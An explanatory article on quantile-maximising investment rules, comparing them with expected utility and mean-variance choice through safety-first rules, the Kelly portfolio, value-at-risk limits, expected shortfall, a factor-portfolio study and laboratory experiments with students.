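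Because of this gap in values, the two rules choose different portfolios once a safe asset is available. Suppose the original market gains a safe asset that returns 2 per cent. The best risky portfolio to combine with it has a mean of 13.3 per cent and a standard deviation of 19.4 per cent, which gives about 0.58 points of mean above the safe return for each point of standard deviation. The quantile maximiser requires 1.645 points, so this investor holds only the safe asset. The investor with γ = 15.7 puts about 19 per cent of wealth into the risky portfolio and the rest into the safe asset.

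David Pyle and Stephen Turnovsky established this contrast in 1970 for rules that limit the chance of a bad outcome. *Safety-First Models Based on Sample Statistics* (Atwood, Watts and Helmers, 1985) summarises their result. A suitably chosen expected-utility model gives the same solutions as these rules when mean and variance determine the distribution and investors can neither borrow nor lend. With borrowing or safe lending, the rules' results are no longer consistent with expected utility.

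### Three safety-first rules

The rules that Pyle and Turnovsky studied differ in what the investor fixes in advance. Under Andrew Roy's 1952 rule, the investor fixes a floor and minimises the chance of falling to it or below. Under Lester Telser's 1955 rule, the investor fixes both a floor and an acceptable chance of falling that low, then maximises the mean among the portfolios that meet the limit. Under Shinji Kataoka's 1963 rule, the investor fixes only the acceptable chance and chooses the portfolio with the highest floor that meets it. For continuous returns, Kataoka's rule is quantile maximisation with τ equal to the acceptable chance.

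In the original market, without a safe asset, the three rules give these choices:

| Rule | Mean (%) | Standard deviation (%) | τ with the same choice | γ with the same choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kataoka, chance of 5 per cent | 6.6 | 10.5 | 0.05 | 15.7 |
| Roy, floor of 0 | 10.0 | 14.1 | 0.24 | 5.0 |
| Telser, floor of −20 per cent, chance of 5 per cent | 14.1 | 20.7 | 0.28 | 2.8 |

Roy's investor maximises (μ − floor)/σ, the number of standard deviations by which the mean exceeds the floor. With a floor of zero, the best portfolio has a ratio of 0.71, so its return is zero or less with probability 0.24. A quantile maximiser with τ = 0.24 chooses the same portfolio, and the highest quantile available is zero.

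Telser's investor takes more risk than Kataoka's, although both accept a 5 per cent chance of a shortfall. Kataoka's portfolio has a 5 per cent chance of returning less than −10.7 per cent, which is well above Telser's floor of −20 per cent, so Telser's investor can take more risk to raise the mean return. If the floor were −10.7 per cent, the two would choose the same portfolio, and with any higher floor Telser's problem would have no solution.

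Ding and Lu compare the rules by the Sharpe ratio, which is the mean return minus a benchmark return, divided by the standard deviation. With the floor in Roy's and Telser's rules as the benchmark, they find that Kataoka's portfolio always has a higher ratio than Telser's unless the two coincide. This is largely because Telser's investor accepts risk up to the limit in return for a higher mean, which lowers the ratio to the minimum the limit allows. With the floor of −20 per cent, the ratio is 1.645 for Telser's portfolio and about 2.5 for Kataoka's. An investor who values the higher mean has no reason to see the lower ratio as a defect.

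A more practical difference is that Roy's problem has no finite solution in this market if the floor is at least 5 per cent, the mean of the least risky portfolio, because the investor can always improve the odds a little with larger long and short positions. Kataoka's problem has a solution for every acceptable chance below 0.31. The algorithm in *Stochastic Programming with Aspiration or Fractile Criteria* can also maximise the chance of exceeding a fixed payoff, and for both objectives it shows how much the planner must give up for a higher mean.

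Arzac asked whether Telser's rule could fit expected utility more generally. It can't if the acceptable chance of ruin is fixed, because no increase in the mean would compensate for exceeding that chance even slightly. But if the investor cares only about the mean and the chance of ruin, and trades one against the other in accordance with the expected-utility axioms, utility must equal wealth, minus a fixed penalty whenever wealth is below the survival level. For normally distributed assets whose means exceed that level, Arzac showed that varying the acceptable chance in Telser's rule gives the same portfolios as the efficient frontier, and that each maximizes expected utility for some size of penalty.

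Without normality, Telser's rule can select a portfolio that is best for no penalty. In an example of Arzac's with two discrete assets, the rule selects one of three portfolios, depending on the acceptable chance:

| Chance of ruin | Mean wealth |
|---|---|
| 0.35 | 0.89 |
| 0.55 | 0.97 |
| 0.75 | 1.12 |

Choosing between the first and last portfolios by coin toss would give a chance of ruin of 0.55 and a mean of 1.005, which beats the middle portfolio. The penalised utility of the coin toss is the average of the two portfolios' penalised utilities, so at least one of them is better than the middle portfolio, whatever the penalty. An investor who fixes the acceptable chance of ruin at 0.55 still chooses the middle portfolio.

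### The median and the Kelly portfolio

The comparison of τ with γ showed that when wealth is lognormal, a median maximiser ranks all portfolios in the same order as a log investor. The median and expected-utility rankings also agree when returns are symmetric, but here the matching utility function is concave. Both investors choose the Kelly portfolio, which maximises the average logarithm of wealth.

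The agreement requires every available portfolio to have lognormal wealth. This condition usually fails in a single period, because a mixture of a lognormal asset and cash isn't lognormal. Suppose a safe asset returns 2 per cent and the logarithm of a risky asset's gross return is normal with a mean of 0.05 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The median return on the risky asset is about 5.1 per cent, so a median maximiser who can't borrow puts all their wealth into it, while the log investor puts in about 63 per cent.

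Repeated betting with a fixed stake shows how the agreement can emerge over time. Suppose a gambler wins each even-money bet with probability 2/3 and decides at the start to stake the same fraction f of current wealth every time. After n bets with N wins, each unit of initial wealth has become

(1 + f)^N × (1 − f)^(n − N).

The final fortune rises with the number of wins, N, so the median fortune is the fortune at the median N. The stake that maximises the median fortune is the share of wins minus the share of losses at that median. A log investor always stakes the expected share of wins minus the expected share of losses, which is one third.

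| Number of bets | Median number of wins | Stake that maximises the median |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 100% |
| 2 | 1 | 0% |
| 3 | 2 | 33% |
| 4 | 3 | 50% |
| 10 | 7 | 40% |
| 30 | 20 | 33% |
| 100 | 67 | 34% |

With one bet, the median maximiser stakes everything. With two, the median outcome is one win and one loss, so the best stake is zero. As the number of bets grows, the median share of wins approaches 2/3 and the best stake approaches 1/3.

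*The Kelly system maximizes median fortune* (Ethier, 2004) extended a result he published in 1988 under asymptotic assumptions, which might have raised doubts about its practical use. Ethier argues that maximising the median is a desirable property of the Kelly system. He and colleagues describe the result as applying in some special markets and among portfolios that stay constant over time. Both restrictions matter. An investor who could commit to any trading plan would reach a higher median with a very different plan (see the earlier section on one safe and one risky asset).

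The Kelly portfolio can be risky even when both rules choose it. Ziemba (2016), in *A response to Professor Paul A. Samuelson's objections to Kelly capital growth*, lists maximising the median among its good properties and extremely large bets on favourable short-term opportunities among its bad ones. In the example with 30 bets, median final wealth is about 5.5 times initial wealth, but the chance of a loss is about 17 per cent. A gambler who maximised the 0.1-quantile would stake less.

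### Can one τ represent a committee?

A pension board may include one trustee who judges portfolios by their 0.05-quantile and another who judges them by their median. Nguyen asks when such a group can choose by a single quantile. He requires the group to respect unanimity, meaning that if every member likes one portfolio at least as much as another, the group must too. When the portfolios can have any distribution, the group's quantile level meets this requirement only if it is one of the members' own levels, so that member in effect decides for the group.

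A compromise in between can go against everyone. Suppose two members have τ = 0.1 and τ = 0.5, and the group adopts 0.3.

| Portfolio | 0.1-quantile | 0.3-quantile | 0.5-quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| X: 80 with probability 0.2, otherwise 100 | 80 | 100 | 100 |
| Y: 85 with probability 0.4, otherwise 105 | 85 | 85 | 105 |

Both members prefer Y, but the group chooses X. To fix this, Nguyen ranks portfolios by a weighted average of the members' own quantiles. With equal weights, Y scores 95 and X scores 90.

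Unanimity is a much weaker requirement if it has to hold only for comparisons between a risky portfolio and a sure amount. Any group level between the lowest and highest member levels then satisfies it. For instance, if members with levels 0.1 and 0.3 both value a portfolio above a sure 90, then its 0.1-quantile and 0.3-quantile are both above 90, and so is every quantile between them.

With elliptical returns, a single level works for all comparisons. Each member's quantile is the mean plus a constant times the standard deviation, so the weighted average of the quantiles has the same form, with the average of the members' constants. Some single τ has exactly that constant. The group should therefore average the values of k_τ and not the levels themselves. Nguyen works out three equally weighted committees for normal returns:

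| Members' levels | Average constant | Equivalent τ | Plain average of the levels |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05, 0.10, 0.50 | −0.976 | 0.165 | 0.217 |
| 0.05, 0.50, 0.90 | −0.121 | 0.452 | 0.483 |
| 0.50, 0.75, 0.90 | 0.652 | 0.743 | 0.717 |

With the original frontier and no safe asset, the committee in the first row would choose a portfolio with a mean of about 8.0 per cent and a standard deviation of about 11.6 per cent, as would an investor with γ = 8.4. The median member, acting alone, would want unlimited positions, but the committee has a best portfolio because of its two cautious members. The committees in the other two rows have no best portfolio, because their average constants are above −0.5.

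## Skewed returns, rare losses and options: where the choices separate

When returns are elliptical, the mean and standard deviation determine every quantile. The payoffs of options, insurance contracts and risky bonds have very different shapes, so two assets can have the same mean and standard deviation but very different quantiles.

### Same mean, same variance, opposite skew

Asset P returns 10 per cent with probability 0.9 and loses 40 per cent otherwise, like a business that sells disaster insurance. Asset L returns nothing with probability 0.9 and gains 50 per cent otherwise, like a deposit with a lottery ticket attached. Both have a mean return of 5 per cent and a standard deviation of 15 per cent, and L's return distribution is the mirror image of P's around the mean.

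| Investor | Value of P (%) | Value of L (%) | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean-variance, γ = 3 | 1.6 | 1.6 | indifferent |
| Log utility | 3.5 | 4.1 | L |
| Quantile maximiser, τ = 0.05 | −40 | 0 | L |
| Quantile maximiser, τ = 0.25 | 10 | 0 | P |

To see why the log investor prefers L, take the expansion behind the Arrow-Pratt formula one term further. With mean m and deviation z,

E[u(m + z)] ≈ u(m) + ½u″(m)σ² + ⅙u‴(m)E[z³].

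The first two terms are the same for both assets. With returns written as fractions, the average cubed deviation, E[z³], is −0.009 for P and +0.009 for L. For log utility, u‴(x) = 2/x³ is positive, so the last term favours L. This term accounts for most of the difference in expected utility.

Any investor whose utility function has a positive third derivative, u‴, everywhere prefers L. This includes every investor whose absolute risk aversion, A(x), falls with wealth, because A(x) can fall only where u‴ is positive. An investor with quadratic utility is indifferent because u‴ is zero.

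A quantile maximiser has no consistent attitude to skewness. Investors with τ up to 0.1 choose L, those with τ above 0.1 and up to 0.9 choose P, and those with τ above 0.9 choose L again.

### How loosely mean and variance fix a quantile

In *Managing Portfolios Across the Return Distribution*, Baruník, Sárkány and Janásek give a general recipe for assets like P. For a crash probability p, the crash return is σ√((1 − p)/p) below the mean and the other return is σ√(p/(1 − p)) above it. The mean and standard deviation are then the same for every p, and p = 0.1 gives asset P. They compare this crash asset with a normal one for τ up to p, where the crash asset's quantile is usually much worse. Just above p, the crash asset has the higher quantile. At τ = 0.25, for example, P's quantile is 10 per cent and the normal asset's is −5.1 per cent.

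By the one-sided Chebyshev inequality, no distribution with the same mean and standard deviation can have a lower or higher τ-quantile than assets of this kind. An asset can reach the lower limit but can only get arbitrarily close to the upper one. For a mean of 5 per cent and a standard deviation of 15 per cent, the limits are as follows:

| τ | Lowest possible quantile (%) | Normal return (%) | Highest possible quantile (%) |
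|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | −60.4 | −19.7 | 8.4 |
| 0.10 | −40.0 | −14.2 | 10.0 |
| 0.25 | −21.0 | −5.1 | 13.7 |
| 0.50 | −10.0 | 5.0 | 20.0 |

An investor with τ = 0.05 who knows only the mean and standard deviation of the return can't tell whether its 0.05 quantile is a loss of 60 per cent or a gain of 8 per cent.

### Losses that do not count

A quantile maximiser ignores losses with a total probability below τ, however large they are, and so is willing to insure other people against rare disasters for a very low premium.

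Suppose an investor with wealth of 100 and τ = 0.05 can sell storm insurance. Each policy pays out 100 if a particular storm strikes, which has probability 0.02, so the expected payout is 2. Selling one policy for a premium of 3 raises the 0.05-quantile of wealth from 100 to 103. The investor would sell it even for a premium of 0.01. An investor with log utility and the same wealth would sell it only for a premium of about 5.9 or more.

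A second policy, on an independent storm, raises the chance of any payout to 0.0396 and the quantile to 106. A third raises the chance to 0.0588, and the quantile falls to 9. If every policy instead covers the same storm, the chance of a payout stays at 0.02 however many the investor sells. Ten such policies give a quantile of 130, but a storm would leave the investor 870 in debt. The quantile rule therefore favors a concentration of risk that an insurer would normally avoid.

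### Insurance for ordinary losses only

The same investor may be unwilling to pay for disaster insurance. A quantile investor with 100 who faces a 2 per cent chance of losing 80 would pay nothing for cover if τ = 0.05, but up to 80 if τ = 0.01. The log investor would pay up to 3.2, twice the fair price of 1.6.

Rostek applies the rule to Medicare Part D, the US prescription-drug benefit that began in 2006. Under the standard plan at the time, patients paid a deductible of $265 and then a quarter of their costs up to a limit of $2,400. Above the limit they paid the full cost, until their total spending was high enough for partial cover to resume. Patients call this gap the "donut hole".

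In Rostek's simplified model, drug costs are equally likely to fall anywhere between zero and a maximum, here set at 100, and insurers charge a fair price. A plan pays some share of costs up to a limit, and the patient pays everything above the limit. At that price, every expected-utility maximiser with a concave u buys complete cover.

A quantile maximiser looks only at the year in which drug costs are at their (1 − τ)-quantile, c = 100(1 − τ). A plan that pays all costs up to a limit K has a fair premium of K − K²/200. As long as K is below c, the patient's total spending in that year is

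(c − K) + (K − K²/200) = c − K²/200,

which falls as K rises. Once K is above c, a higher limit only adds to the premium. The best limit is therefore c itself.

| Patient | Limit | Premium | Highest possible total spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected utility, any concave u | 100 | 50.0 | 50.0 |
| τ = 0.10 | 90 | 49.5 | 59.5 |
| τ = 0.25 | 75 | 46.9 | 71.9 |
| τ = 0.50 | 50 | 37.5 | 87.5 |

Rostek draws four testable predictions from the model. Nobody with τ above zero insures completely, even at a fair price, and some people buy no insurance. More cautious people buy at least as much cover as less cautious people. If all plans cost the same, more cautious people choose a smaller gap in cover and pay a share of their small bills, while less cautious people choose better cover for small bills and a larger gap.

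The fourth prediction is that moderate changes in the insurer's share hardly affect high-τ patients, and that moderate changes in the limit hardly affect low-τ patients. The claim about high-τ patients doesn't follow from the model with uniform costs. At a given premium, the insurer's share matters to any patient with τ below 1. Raising the limit makes no difference to patients whose c is already below it, most of whom have a high τ.

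In practice, patients know something about their own drug costs and premiums include a markup, so the variety of plans people buy is weak evidence for the quantile rule. Which losses they insure is better evidence. Arrow showed in the 1960s that when premiums include a proportional markup, a risk-averse expected-utility maximiser should bear losses up to a deductible and insure everything above it. The quantile maximiser insures the small losses and bears the large ones.

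### When the investor can buy any payoff

So far the investor has chosen among a few assets or contracts, but a full set of options lets an investor buy almost any pattern of final wealth. Suppose there are four equally likely states of the world, and a claim that pays 1 in only one state costs 0.15, 0.20, 0.25 or 0.40, depending on the state. The most expensive state might be a recession, when money is scarce. The prices add up to 1, so a guaranteed 100 costs 100 and the safe interest rate is zero.

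An investor with 100 and τ = 0.30 can buy nothing in one state, because its probability of 0.25 is below τ, but not in two. The best state to skip is the most expensive one. Wealth above the quantile is wasted, so the investor buys the same amount in each of the other three states. One unit in each of the three costs 0.60 in total, so the investor gets 100/0.60 = 166.7 in each.

The log investor equates marginal utility per unit of cost across states, which means spending 25 on each and receiving payoffs of 166.7, 125, 100 and 62.5. At τ = 0.30, the quantile maximiser values that pattern at only 100. The log investor would reject the quantile maximiser's pattern at any price, because it pays zero in some state and the logarithm of zero is minus infinity.

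| τ | Payoff in the states the investor buys | States left empty |
|---|---|---|
| up to 0.25 | 100.0 | none |
| above 0.25, up to 0.50 | 166.7 | the dearest |
| above 0.50, up to 0.75 | 285.7 | the two dearest |
| above 0.75 | 666.7 | all but the cheapest |

With many small states, the investor ranks them by price per unit of probability, buys nothing in the most expensive ones up to a total probability just under τ, and buys an equal payoff in each of the rest. The resulting portfolio is a digital option, which pays a fixed amount if some event happens and nothing otherwise.

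A digital option also gives the best chance of reaching a fixed target, as Xue Dong He and Xun Yu Zhou showed in 2011, according to *Distributionally robust goal-reaching optimization in the presence of background risk* (2021). The 2021 paper adds a background risk, which the investor can't trade. The best payoff is still a digital option, but its size and the event that triggers it depend on the distribution of the background risk.

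In the lognormal market used earlier, with a safe return of 2 per cent, an excess return of 5 per cent and a volatility of 18 per cent, an investor with 100 can buy the following one-year digital options.

| τ | Payoff if the option pays | Payoff if shares had no excess return |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 104.1 | 103.0 |
| 0.05 | 111.6 | 107.4 |
| 0.10 | 121.1 | 113.3 |
| 0.30 | 170.7 | 145.7 |

When these four investors could choose only between the risky asset and the safe one, all four held the safe asset and ended with 102. When they can also trade options, each accepts losing everything with probability almost τ. The last column shows that they would do so even without any reward for bearing risk, because giving up any payoff in some states leaves more money to buy payoffs in the others.

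*Optimal Payoffs under State-dependent Preferences* (2013) suggests that investors may dislike such a payoff because it depends entirely on where the market stands on the final day. An investor who can't buy the option could try to replicate it by trading, but near the end a small market move can require an enormous position. *Hedging Goals* (2021) warns that an investor who rebalances only at intervals can lose far more than the initial stake. It suggests approximating the digital option with a call spread, made by buying a call option and selling another with a slightly higher strike price. The payoff then slopes up between the two strikes instead of jumping.

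An institution that can buy put options but not sell them behaves more prudently than one that can do both. *Optimal Risk Management Using Options* works out which put minimises value at risk for an institution that already holds a risky asset, and finds that the best strike price doesn't depend on how much the institution spends. Each unit of money spent on a put with strike X and price p(X) buys a payoff of (X − S)/p(X) when the asset ends at its τ-quantile S, so the best strike maximises this ratio. The put also pays out when the asset ends below S, so it protects against the worst losses too. If the institution could also sell options, it could undo that protection by selling puts that pay only below S. The premiums would raise the quantile of its final wealth, and the added losses would be too far down the distribution to lower it.

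### What a value-at-risk limit does to an expected-utility maximiser

Few institutions maximise a quantile, but many work under a value-at-risk limit. *Value-at-Risk-Based Risk Management* (Basak and Shapiro, 2001) studies an expected-utility maximiser who must keep the chance of ending below a floor at or below some level α. The investor can trade continuously in a complete market, where trading can produce any payoff. The problem therefore reduces to a single choice of final wealth, so its solution also applies to a one-period investor who can buy any payoff.

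The investor divides the states into three groups by price. In the cheap states, the investor behaves much as if there were no limit. In the middle group, wealth equals the floor. In the most expensive states, which have a total probability of α, the investor buys no protection because it costs the most there. Neither wealth nor risk aversion affects which states the investor leaves unprotected.

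The four-state market shows the effect on a log investor who must end with at least the floor in three of the four states:

| Limit | State price 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 | 0.40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 166.7 | 125.0 | 100.0 | 62.5 |
| Floor of 110 | 161.1 | 120.8 | 110.0 | 60.4 |
| Floor of 150 | 150.0 | 150.0 | 150.0 | 25.0 |

To raise wealth in the third state, the investor takes money from the other states, including the worst one, so the limit makes the worst outcome worse. The highest floor that an investor with 100 could meet is 166.7, which leaves nothing for the worst state. The τ = 0.30 investor chooses this same payoff without being required to.

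Basak and Shapiro prove that, with constant relative risk aversion and a lognormal market, a value-at-risk limit never reduces expected losses in the worst states. They propose limiting the market value of all shortfalls below the floor instead. Losses in the worst states are often two to ten times as large under a value-at-risk limit as under this alternative. But in the cases they calculate, the value-at-risk limit makes these losses only 1 to 10 per cent larger than with no limit. Most of the gap between the two limits therefore comes from the alternative reducing losses.

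The result also depends on how prices move. *Value-at-risk-based risk management in a jump-diffusion model* finds that the risk of sudden jumps pushes the investor towards protecting all states, which eases the problem. Findings on market volatility are mixed. In Basak and Shapiro's model, investors with value-at-risk limits make share prices more volatile in falling markets and less volatile in rising ones. Berkelaar, Cumperayot and Kouwenberg build on that model in *The effect of VaR-based risk management on asset prices* and find that such investors tend to reduce volatility.

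### Expected shortfall and what it costs

The best-known remedy is expected shortfall, the average outcome in the worst fraction τ of cases, which falls when a rare loss gets larger. At τ = 0.25, asset P has an expected shortfall of −10 per cent and L has one of zero, so an investor who maximises expected shortfall prefers L, as the log investor does. This investor would also stop selling storm insurance at low premiums. At τ = 0.05, they would want at least 40 for the first policy, which has an expected payout of 2.

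That is twenty times the fair price, and nearly seven times what the log investor asks. An investor who maximises expected shortfall can be extremely cautious because the measure gives no weight to the better outcomes. Like the quantile rule, it also leads to all-or-nothing choices. In the four-state market, the investor buys a sure 100 for every τ up to 0.625. Just above that level, they switch to a portfolio that pays 166.7 in the three cheap states and nothing in the fourth.

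Basak and Shapiro's alternative avoids this jump because the investor still maximises a concave utility function, and the shortfall enters only as a constraint. In the four-state market, suppose the log investor can choose only payoffs whose shortfalls relative to 110 have a total market value of at most 15. The investor then chooses payoffs of 143.3, 110, 110 and 72.5. Compared with having no limit, the worst state pays 10 more and the best state pays 23 less.

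Expected shortfall also lacks the quantile's independence from utility, and it is harder to estimate. At τ = 0.05, its sampling error in a large sample is about 17 per cent larger than the quantile's if returns are normal, and about twice as large if they follow a Student t distribution with four degrees of freedom. Expected shortfall does not exist if the lower tail has no finite mean.

### Eleven factors out of sample

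Baruník and colleagues test quantile rules on daily US returns for eleven factors, which are portfolios that capture broad patterns in share returns. The factors are the whole market, five styles such as value and momentum, and five industry groups. A learning algorithm estimates the quantiles of current and future payoffs and adjusts the portfolio weights to raise the chosen quantile. The researchers train it on five years of data, apply it to the next two, add those two years to the training data and repeat. All results are after trading costs and come from years not yet in the training data.

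They compare three quantile policies with a fixed mean-variance portfolio and with a rule that adjusts the weights when market volatility changes.

| Portfolio | Mean (% a year) | Standard deviation (% a year) | Average of worst 5% of returns (%) | Largest fall from a peak (%) | Sharpe ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed mean-variance | 7.96 | 9.21 | −1.36 | 21.4 | 0.87 |
| Market-volatility rule | 8.81 | 13.32 | −2.02 | 35.3 | 0.66 |
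| τ = 0.1 | 7.10 | 7.59 | −1.13 | 21.3 | 0.94 |
| τ = 0.5 | 8.63 | 10.11 | −1.51 | 27.0 | 0.85 |
| τ = 0.9 | 9.46 | 11.92 | −1.79 | 33.3 | 0.79 |

The study labels the worst 5 per cent as monthly returns, but their size fits daily returns. Risk and mean return both rise with τ, in line with the theory. When a factor's worst recent returns have deteriorated, the τ = 0.1 policy cuts its holding of that factor most sharply and the τ = 0.9 policy cuts it least.

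It is fairer to judge each policy by the quantile it targets. Over periods of 21 trading days, the τ = 0.1 policy's 0.1-quantile is 1.53 percentage points higher than the market-volatility rule's, and 2.27 points higher when volatility is high. The median policy's median is 0.09 points lower than the rule's overall, but higher when volatility is high. The τ = 0.9 policy's 0.9-quantile is lower than the rule's, both overall and when volatility is high.

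The τ = 0.1 policy could succeed at this quantile without any ability to estimate the tails of the return distribution. If monthly returns were normal with the means and standard deviations in the table, the policy would beat the market-volatility rule by about 2 points at this quantile, simply because it is less volatile. The fixed portfolio would beat the rule by about 1.5 points.

A tougher benchmark scales each factor by its own volatility. The τ = 0.1 policy has worse average tail losses than this benchmark in all four market conditions that the researchers report, by 0.69 percentage points when volatility is high. They acknowledge that volatility scaling already does much of what the cautious policy does, and argue that the quantile policy adds value only in some periods.

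The study is of limited use to a one-period investor because its period-by-period objective differs from the quantile of wealth on a fixed final date. It also doesn't train an expected-utility maximiser with the same algorithm and information, so we can't tell whether its results come from the quantile objective or the flexible learning method.

The researchers also look for quantile preferences in flows into and out of 11,818 US investment funds between 2020 and 2025. A fund's recent 0.1-quantile return predicts inflows more than twice as strongly for income funds as for ordinary funds, and only weakly for growth funds. This suggests that investors in different funds care about different parts of the return distribution, but expected-utility maximisers with different degrees of risk aversion could also produce it, since the more risk-averse ones care more about bad returns.

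## Experiments on which rule people follow

Experiments are better than fund flows for showing which rule people follow, because researchers set every payoff and probability. Researchers have run two such experiments with students at the University of Arizona, one with lotteries and one with small portfolios.

### Lotteries that turn on one probability

In early 2020, de Castro and colleagues asked 61 undergraduates to make 242 choices between two lotteries. Lottery A paid $6 with probability p and $10 otherwise. Lottery B paid $2 with probability q and a top prize of either $16 or $24 otherwise. Both p and q ranged from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1, and each student faced every combination of p and q at both top prizes.

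Both of A's payoffs lie between B's two payoffs, so a quantile maximiser chooses B whenever τ is greater than q, regardless of p. For example, suppose B pays $2 or $16 with equal probability, for a mean of $9. A risk-neutral student takes A if A pays a sure $10, but takes B if A pays a sure $6. A quantile maximiser with τ = 0.4 takes A in both cases, and one with τ = 0.6 takes B in both. Raising B's top prize to $24 doesn't change a quantile maximiser's choice, but it makes B more attractive to an expected-utility maximiser.

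The students chose B more often when the top prize was $24, so they can't all have been quantile maximisers with a fixed τ. But the increase was smaller than expected utility predicts if risk aversion stays the same, which suggests that some students paid little attention to the size of the prize.

The researchers fitted both rules to each student's choices. For expected utility they used u(x) = x^k, which has a relative risk aversion of 1 − k. The average k was 0.87, which is mild risk aversion. For quantile preferences, the average τ was 0.42, and about 80 per cent of the students had a τ between 0.3 and 0.6. Women were more cautious than men under both rules, and their average τ was 0.38, compared with 0.45 for men. The estimates of τ are coarse because the probabilities were in steps of 0.1, so a student with τ = 0.31 makes the same choices as one with τ = 0.40.

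### How many students the quantile rule fits better

De Castro and colleagues later gave the result as 30 to 50 per cent of individuals, which is the range in the 2020 working paper. The abstract of the published version gives 32 to 55 per cent. The published version also cites work on model comparison and choice errors that the working paper doesn't discuss, so the researchers may have revised their method.

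Part of the working paper's range comes from counting how many of each student's choices each fitted model predicts correctly. The quantile rule did better for 19 students and expected utility for 40, with two ties, which puts the quantile share at 31 per cent.

Those counts assume that a model predicts B when it gives B a probability above 0.5. The researchers also tried cutoffs of 0.4 and 0.6, which raised the number of quantile maximisers to 21 and 25. These changes affect only the expected-utility predictions, because the fitted quantile model always gives B a probability of at most 0.12 or at least 0.95. The higher counts therefore come from cases where the expected-utility model is counted as predicting the option to which it gives the lower probability.

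The margins are also small. On average, expected utility correctly predicted 0.9 percentage points more choices, or about two out of 242. The median lead was about four choices. A few different answers could therefore change how the researchers classified a student.

A better fit also doesn't mean that a student follows the rule exactly. In the lottery experiment, a student who followed the quantile rule exactly would have ignored p and the top prize throughout, but the working paper doesn't count such students. Few people follow expected utility exactly either. In *Convergence to Utility Maximization and the Indifference Hypothesis* (2024), only 17 per cent of participants made choices consistent with it in all 75 decisions.

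### Choosing a rule for a computer

In the second part of the experiment, the students chose one of six rules, and a computer used it to make 121 lottery choices for them. They did this eight times, with different payoffs. Three of the rules were expected-utility rules, which maximised average earnings, the average square root of earnings or the average square of earnings. The other three maximised the amount that the student had at least a 25, 50 or 75 per cent chance of earning.

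This method needs no statistical model of errors. Students chose a quantile rule about 47 per cent of the time, and the most popular rules were average earnings and the median. The researchers classified students by how often they chose from the same family of rules. The last column below shows how many students would fall into each family if everyone chose between the two families by coin toss.

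| Choices from the same family | Quantile | Expected utility | Neither | Expected in each family by chance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| at least 5 of 8 | 19 | 29 | 13 | 22 |
| at least 6 of 8 | 13 | 17 | 31 | 9 |
| at least 7 of 8 | 10 | 12 | 39 | 2 |

The 19 students in the first row are weak evidence for the quantile rule, since coin tossing would produce slightly more. The ten in the last row, 16 per cent of the sample, are much better evidence, because chance would produce only about two. The researchers also report a share of 44 per cent after dropping one of the eight tasks and requiring four choices out of seven. Every student must make at least four of the seven choices from one family, so coin tossing would put half of them in the quantile group.

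The students also had little at stake when choosing between the two most popular rules. With payoffs of $6 and $10 against $2 and $16, maximising the average and maximising the median lead to the same choice in at least 112 of the 121 pairs. Some students may have preferred the description that was easier to understand, since "at least a 50% chance of earning" is a more familiar idea than an average square root.

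### Would a more flexible utility function fit as well?

The lotteries separate the quantile rule from power utility, but not from expected utility in general. Consider a student with these utilities:

| Payoff | $2 | $6 | $10 | $16 | $24 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Utility | 0 | 0.55 | 0.56 | 1 | 1.01 |

This student sees $2 as bad, $6 and $10 as acceptable, and $16 and $24 as good. In all 242 decisions, they maximise expected utility by choosing B exactly when q is 0.4 or lower. A quantile maximiser with τ = 0.45 makes the same choices. Few people would have such a stepped utility function over every amount of money, but some may sort a few small prizes this way.

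The power function is much less flexible. When the researchers estimated k separately for each top prize, average k fell from 0.96 at $16 to 0.77 at $24 for women, and from 1.04 to 0.86 for men. Classifying students with a single k for both prizes therefore puts expected utility at a disadvantage. The researchers acknowledge that a function with more parameters might fit better, but reply that it would be less parsimonious and that a fair comparison would then let τ vary with the stakes.

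A stronger test would use many more payoff levels, or would test the independence axiom directly by adding the same chance of a bad outcome to both lotteries. This addition can change a quantile maximiser's choice but not an expected-utility maximiser's.

### Dividing tokens between two assets

The second experiment is closer to the portfolio problem. In *Experiments on portfolio selection*, De Castro, Galvao and colleagues (2022) gave 71 students 90 tasks each between December 2020 and February 2021. In each task, a student divided 100 tokens between two assets. A risky asset was equally likely to pay any amount in a stated range, such as $0 to $20. In 21 of the tasks, one of the two assets paid a fixed sum instead. The researchers first explained uniform distributions and tested whether the students understood them. The students worked online, on camera, and one randomly chosen task determined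 most of their pay.

The study compares the quantile rule with the mean-variance rule, where γ again measures risk aversion. For each student, the researchers chose the τ that minimised the squared gaps between the τ-quantile of the student's portfolio and the highest τ-quantile available in each task. They estimated γ in the same way from the mean-variance scores. The average τ was 0.32 and the average γ was 4.74. Students who were cautious under one rule were generally cautious under the other.

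The researchers then used these estimates to predict how each student divided the tokens and compared the two rules' squared errors. The estimates came from the same 90 tasks, so this comparison did not test how well the rules forecast new choices.

The mean-variance rule did better for most students, although the quantile rule clearly described a few. The results by type of task were more favourable to the quantile rule:

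| Type of task | Example | Rule with the better fit |
|---|---|---|
| Same lowest payoff | $0–2 or $0–20 | quantile when the ranges differ greatly, otherwise mean-variance |
| Same highest payoff | $8–20 or $0–20 | quantile on one measure, inconclusive on the other |
| Overlapping, one range higher | $2–22 or $0–20 | mostly mean-variance |
| One range inside the other | $8–12 or $0–20 | quantile in many tasks |
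| One fixed payoff | $2 or $0–20 | mixed, with more tasks favouring mean-variance |

The results by student show more directly which rule people follow, although the researchers consider the results by task more informative. The results by task show where each rule works. Both sets come from the same 6,390 allocations.

The tasks with a fixed payoff provide the clearest test, because the quantile rule predicts that students will put all their tokens in one asset. Under this rule, a student with τ = 0.32 should put every token in the $0–20 asset when the fixed payoff is below $6.40, and none when it is above. When the fixed payoff was $2, most students put between zero and a quarter of their tokens in the fixed-payoff asset. As the payoff rose, allocations moved towards that asset more gradually than the rule predicts. The split allocations count against the rule, because a quantile maximiser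 has no reason to split tokens except at the exact point of indifference. The gradual change in the average is weaker evidence, because it could come from students with different values of τ switching at different points.

### Did clearer payoffs lead to quantile choices?

De Castro and colleagues conclude that students behave like quantile maximisers when they can clearly see how the payoff distributions differ, and like mean-variance investors when they can't. They suggest that diversification may be a safe response to a difficult comparison.

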